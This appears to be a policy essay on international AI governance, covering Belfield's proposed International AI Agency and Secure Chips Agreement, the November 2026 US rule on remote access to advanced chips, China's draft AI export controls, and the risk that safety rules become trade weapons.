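Withholding safety research is a poor way to discourage states from leaving an AI safety body. When a state leaves and keeps building powerful systems, the remaining members are safer if its engineers know how to test and control them. Members could reasonably keep to themselves any research that would also help developers build more capable systems. They should publish the rest, even though a state that leaves would then lose little access to it.

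Verification is a burden, but it also gives members a reason to stay. A member that accepts inspectors learns in return whether its rivals are keeping to the limit, much as CoCom's members valued knowing what the others would embargo. A state that left would have to rely on its own intelligence services. But states will miss the inspections only if they are good, and developing good inspections can take years. The IAEA began in 1957 and agreed its standard terms for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s.

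Members are also more willing to stay if they trust others not to take business they have turned down. Under Wassenaar's 60-day timetable for reporting refusals, a developer turned away by a data centre in one country could rent chips in another and train for two months before the second government heard of the refusal. An AI body could require governments to report refusals within a day and bar other members from approving the same request for, say, two weeks. Members would then have time to warn each other and would learn of an attempt to undercut them before training began.

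Trade penalties are more doubtful. A state finds it hard to carry out a threatened penalty that would also hurt itself, as the United States did with the Battle Act. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem because its restrictions on trade with non-members are part of the treaty, so no government has to decide when to impose them. For an AI body, an automatic pause in chip deliveries would be more believable than a general trade embargo, because everyone would know that only a few companies would lose sales.

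### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield proposes combining several of these inducements in an International AI Agency, which would set common safeguards, monitor whether companies and data centres follow them, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. Promoting research and sharing benefits would give countries without large AI industries a reason to join. This role is modelled on the IAEA, which helps its members use nuclear energy as well as checking on them.

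The agency would grow in five phases:

1. Government institutes test the next generation of models.
2. The institutes share data and research through their international network.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at international AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance, first from published documents and later by remote checks on chips.
5. Inspectors try out audits of the largest data centres.

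Alongside the agency, a Secure Chips Agreement would work like the part of the NPT that bars parties from exporting nuclear material to countries that have not placed such material under IAEA safeguards. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later met the conditions could regain access.

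To enforce this, members would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record who owns it. Belfield thinks reports from as few as six companies would be enough to start a registry. Members would then add random audits, followed by security features in the chips. One feature would measure how long a chip takes to answer a coded message, since the reply takes longer if someone has moved the chip far away. Another would slow a chip down or stop it unless it regularly received a fresh certificate.

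One proposed chip feature would prevent a training run from starting until several parties had approved it with their own cryptographic keys. Belfield describes this as "akin to distributing a veto". It would revive CoCom's veto over individual sales in a form that is harder to evade. Kongsberg's employees could convert a two-axis machine after delivery, but a developer with only some of the keys could not start the run. This safeguard would fail if someone found a way to tamper with the chips, and much of the engineering is unfinished. A government might also refuse to run its hospital and banking systems on chips that a foreign power could switch off.

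The plan has a large advantage over Wassenaar because it needs fewer suppliers. Belfield cites counts of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, compared with one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. An agreement among five or six suppliers is easier to reach and police than one among 42. But each supplier is essential. If the Dutch government allowed sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines against the others' wishes, the others could not make up for it.

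Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep requiring more computing power, and accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case. This is a serious limitation. If training efficiency improves 2.2-fold a year, after four years a country with no new chips could use its old ones for training runs that would once have taken about 23 times as much computing power. Denying a country chips can keep it behind the leaders, but does not keep its AI below any fixed level of danger.

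Belfield also expects the agreement to encourage smuggling, to offend countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that import many chips, and to look hostile to China. The reply on China is that American controls already deny it advanced chips, and the agreement would at least offer a way to get them by accepting verified safeguards. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small, but in 2026 the American government considered the risk high enough to restrict sales to five more countries.

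### The American chip rule of November 2026

New American controls on AI chips came into force on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes a gap in earlier rules, which stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips but let them rent the same chips in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, in another country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. The bureau exempts the systems that online shops and social media use to recommend products and posts.

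Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, that many chips could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the absolute limit in the 2025 draft treaty, in about two weeks. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

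Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a company headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. The department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It says they could face consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system.

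These measures needed no vote in Wassenaar and no consent from the five countries. Singapore's response shows how little choice they had. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws, and reports that the government was discussing the details with American officials. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the data centre industry at stake there as booming. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes the dilemmas Southeast Asian governments face in having to police the diversion of chips while deciding whether to build on American or Chinese technology.

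American leverage has limits, though, and the United States can press five countries more easily than most of the world at once. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Industry, partners and allies protested. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and has since formally repealed most of it.

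The new controls also differ from a safety rule because they depend on a company's nationality rather than its safeguards. A data centre in Germany would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer with excellent safeguards, but not to an American developer with none. A Singaporean company that wants chips for local hospitals needs a licence, while an American-owned competitor next door does not. The bureau aims to keep computing power from rivals. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

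### China's draft controls of October 2026

China has begun to build its own leverage. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already published in open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

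The United States now restricts remote use of its chips, while China's draft rules would leave remote use of its models unrestricted. This suits China because its companies gain foreign users by making their models easy to reach. China's commerce ministry also said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The draft therefore gives China much less power over other countries than the United States has through chips. China's controls on critical minerals, which chipmakers and many other industries need, are probably a stronger threat.

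China could use either in reply to the American rule. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a commerce ministry warning of countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the summit did not settle. If each side can hurt the other, both have some reason to negotiate, but they also have a reason to reduce their dependence on each other. Once they had done so, neither could hold the other to an agreement by threatening to cut off access.

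### Entrenchment, rival bodies and trade weapons

A club that controls chips can entrench the states that already lead. Belfield acknowledges that people make the same complaint about the NPT, which divides the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. The complaint is stronger against the Secure Chips Agreement than against the 2025 draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would give up the most, because they do most of the training it forbids. Under the chip agreement, compliant members could keep training larger systems while other countries could not buy the chips they would need to do the same. Published entry conditions and a real share of the benefits would help, but a country that took ten years to meet the conditions would still be about that far behind.

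Exclusion can also lead to rival bodies. China already has one in the World AI Cooperation Organization, so an American-led club would deepen an existing division. Countries might then choose whichever body required less of them. Fewer would do so while only American allies can make the best chips, because joining the laxer body would leave them with slower computers. If Chinese companies caught up, those countries could have both lax rules and good chips. The two bodies could limit the damage by using the same tests and accepting each other's inspections, which is easier to arrange before their standards diverge.

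The November rule best supports the charge that safety rules become trade weapons. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" and said it interfered with normal trade between China and other countries. The exemption for American-owned companies makes the charge hard to dismiss, even though Beijing has an interest in making it. In Shenzhen, the two leaders discussed AI guardrails alongside about $60 billion in tariff cuts and Chinese purchases of American farm products. A government that negotiates over both at once may give up a safeguard to sell more farm products.

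Some of this is avoidable. Independent inspectors, rather than exporting governments, could decide whether a country had broken the rules. The penalty could cover only AI chips and the machines that make them, apply equally to companies of every nationality, and end automatically once inspectors confirmed the breach was over. Other countries would then have more reason to believe that a refusal to export was about safety. But the United States could still keep its own controls for its own purposes, and a company in Singapore that lost a shipment might not know which rules had stopped it. Washington would have to stop using the same chips as leverage in other disputes to make the distinction between safety penalties and its own controls credible, and its November rule does the opposite.
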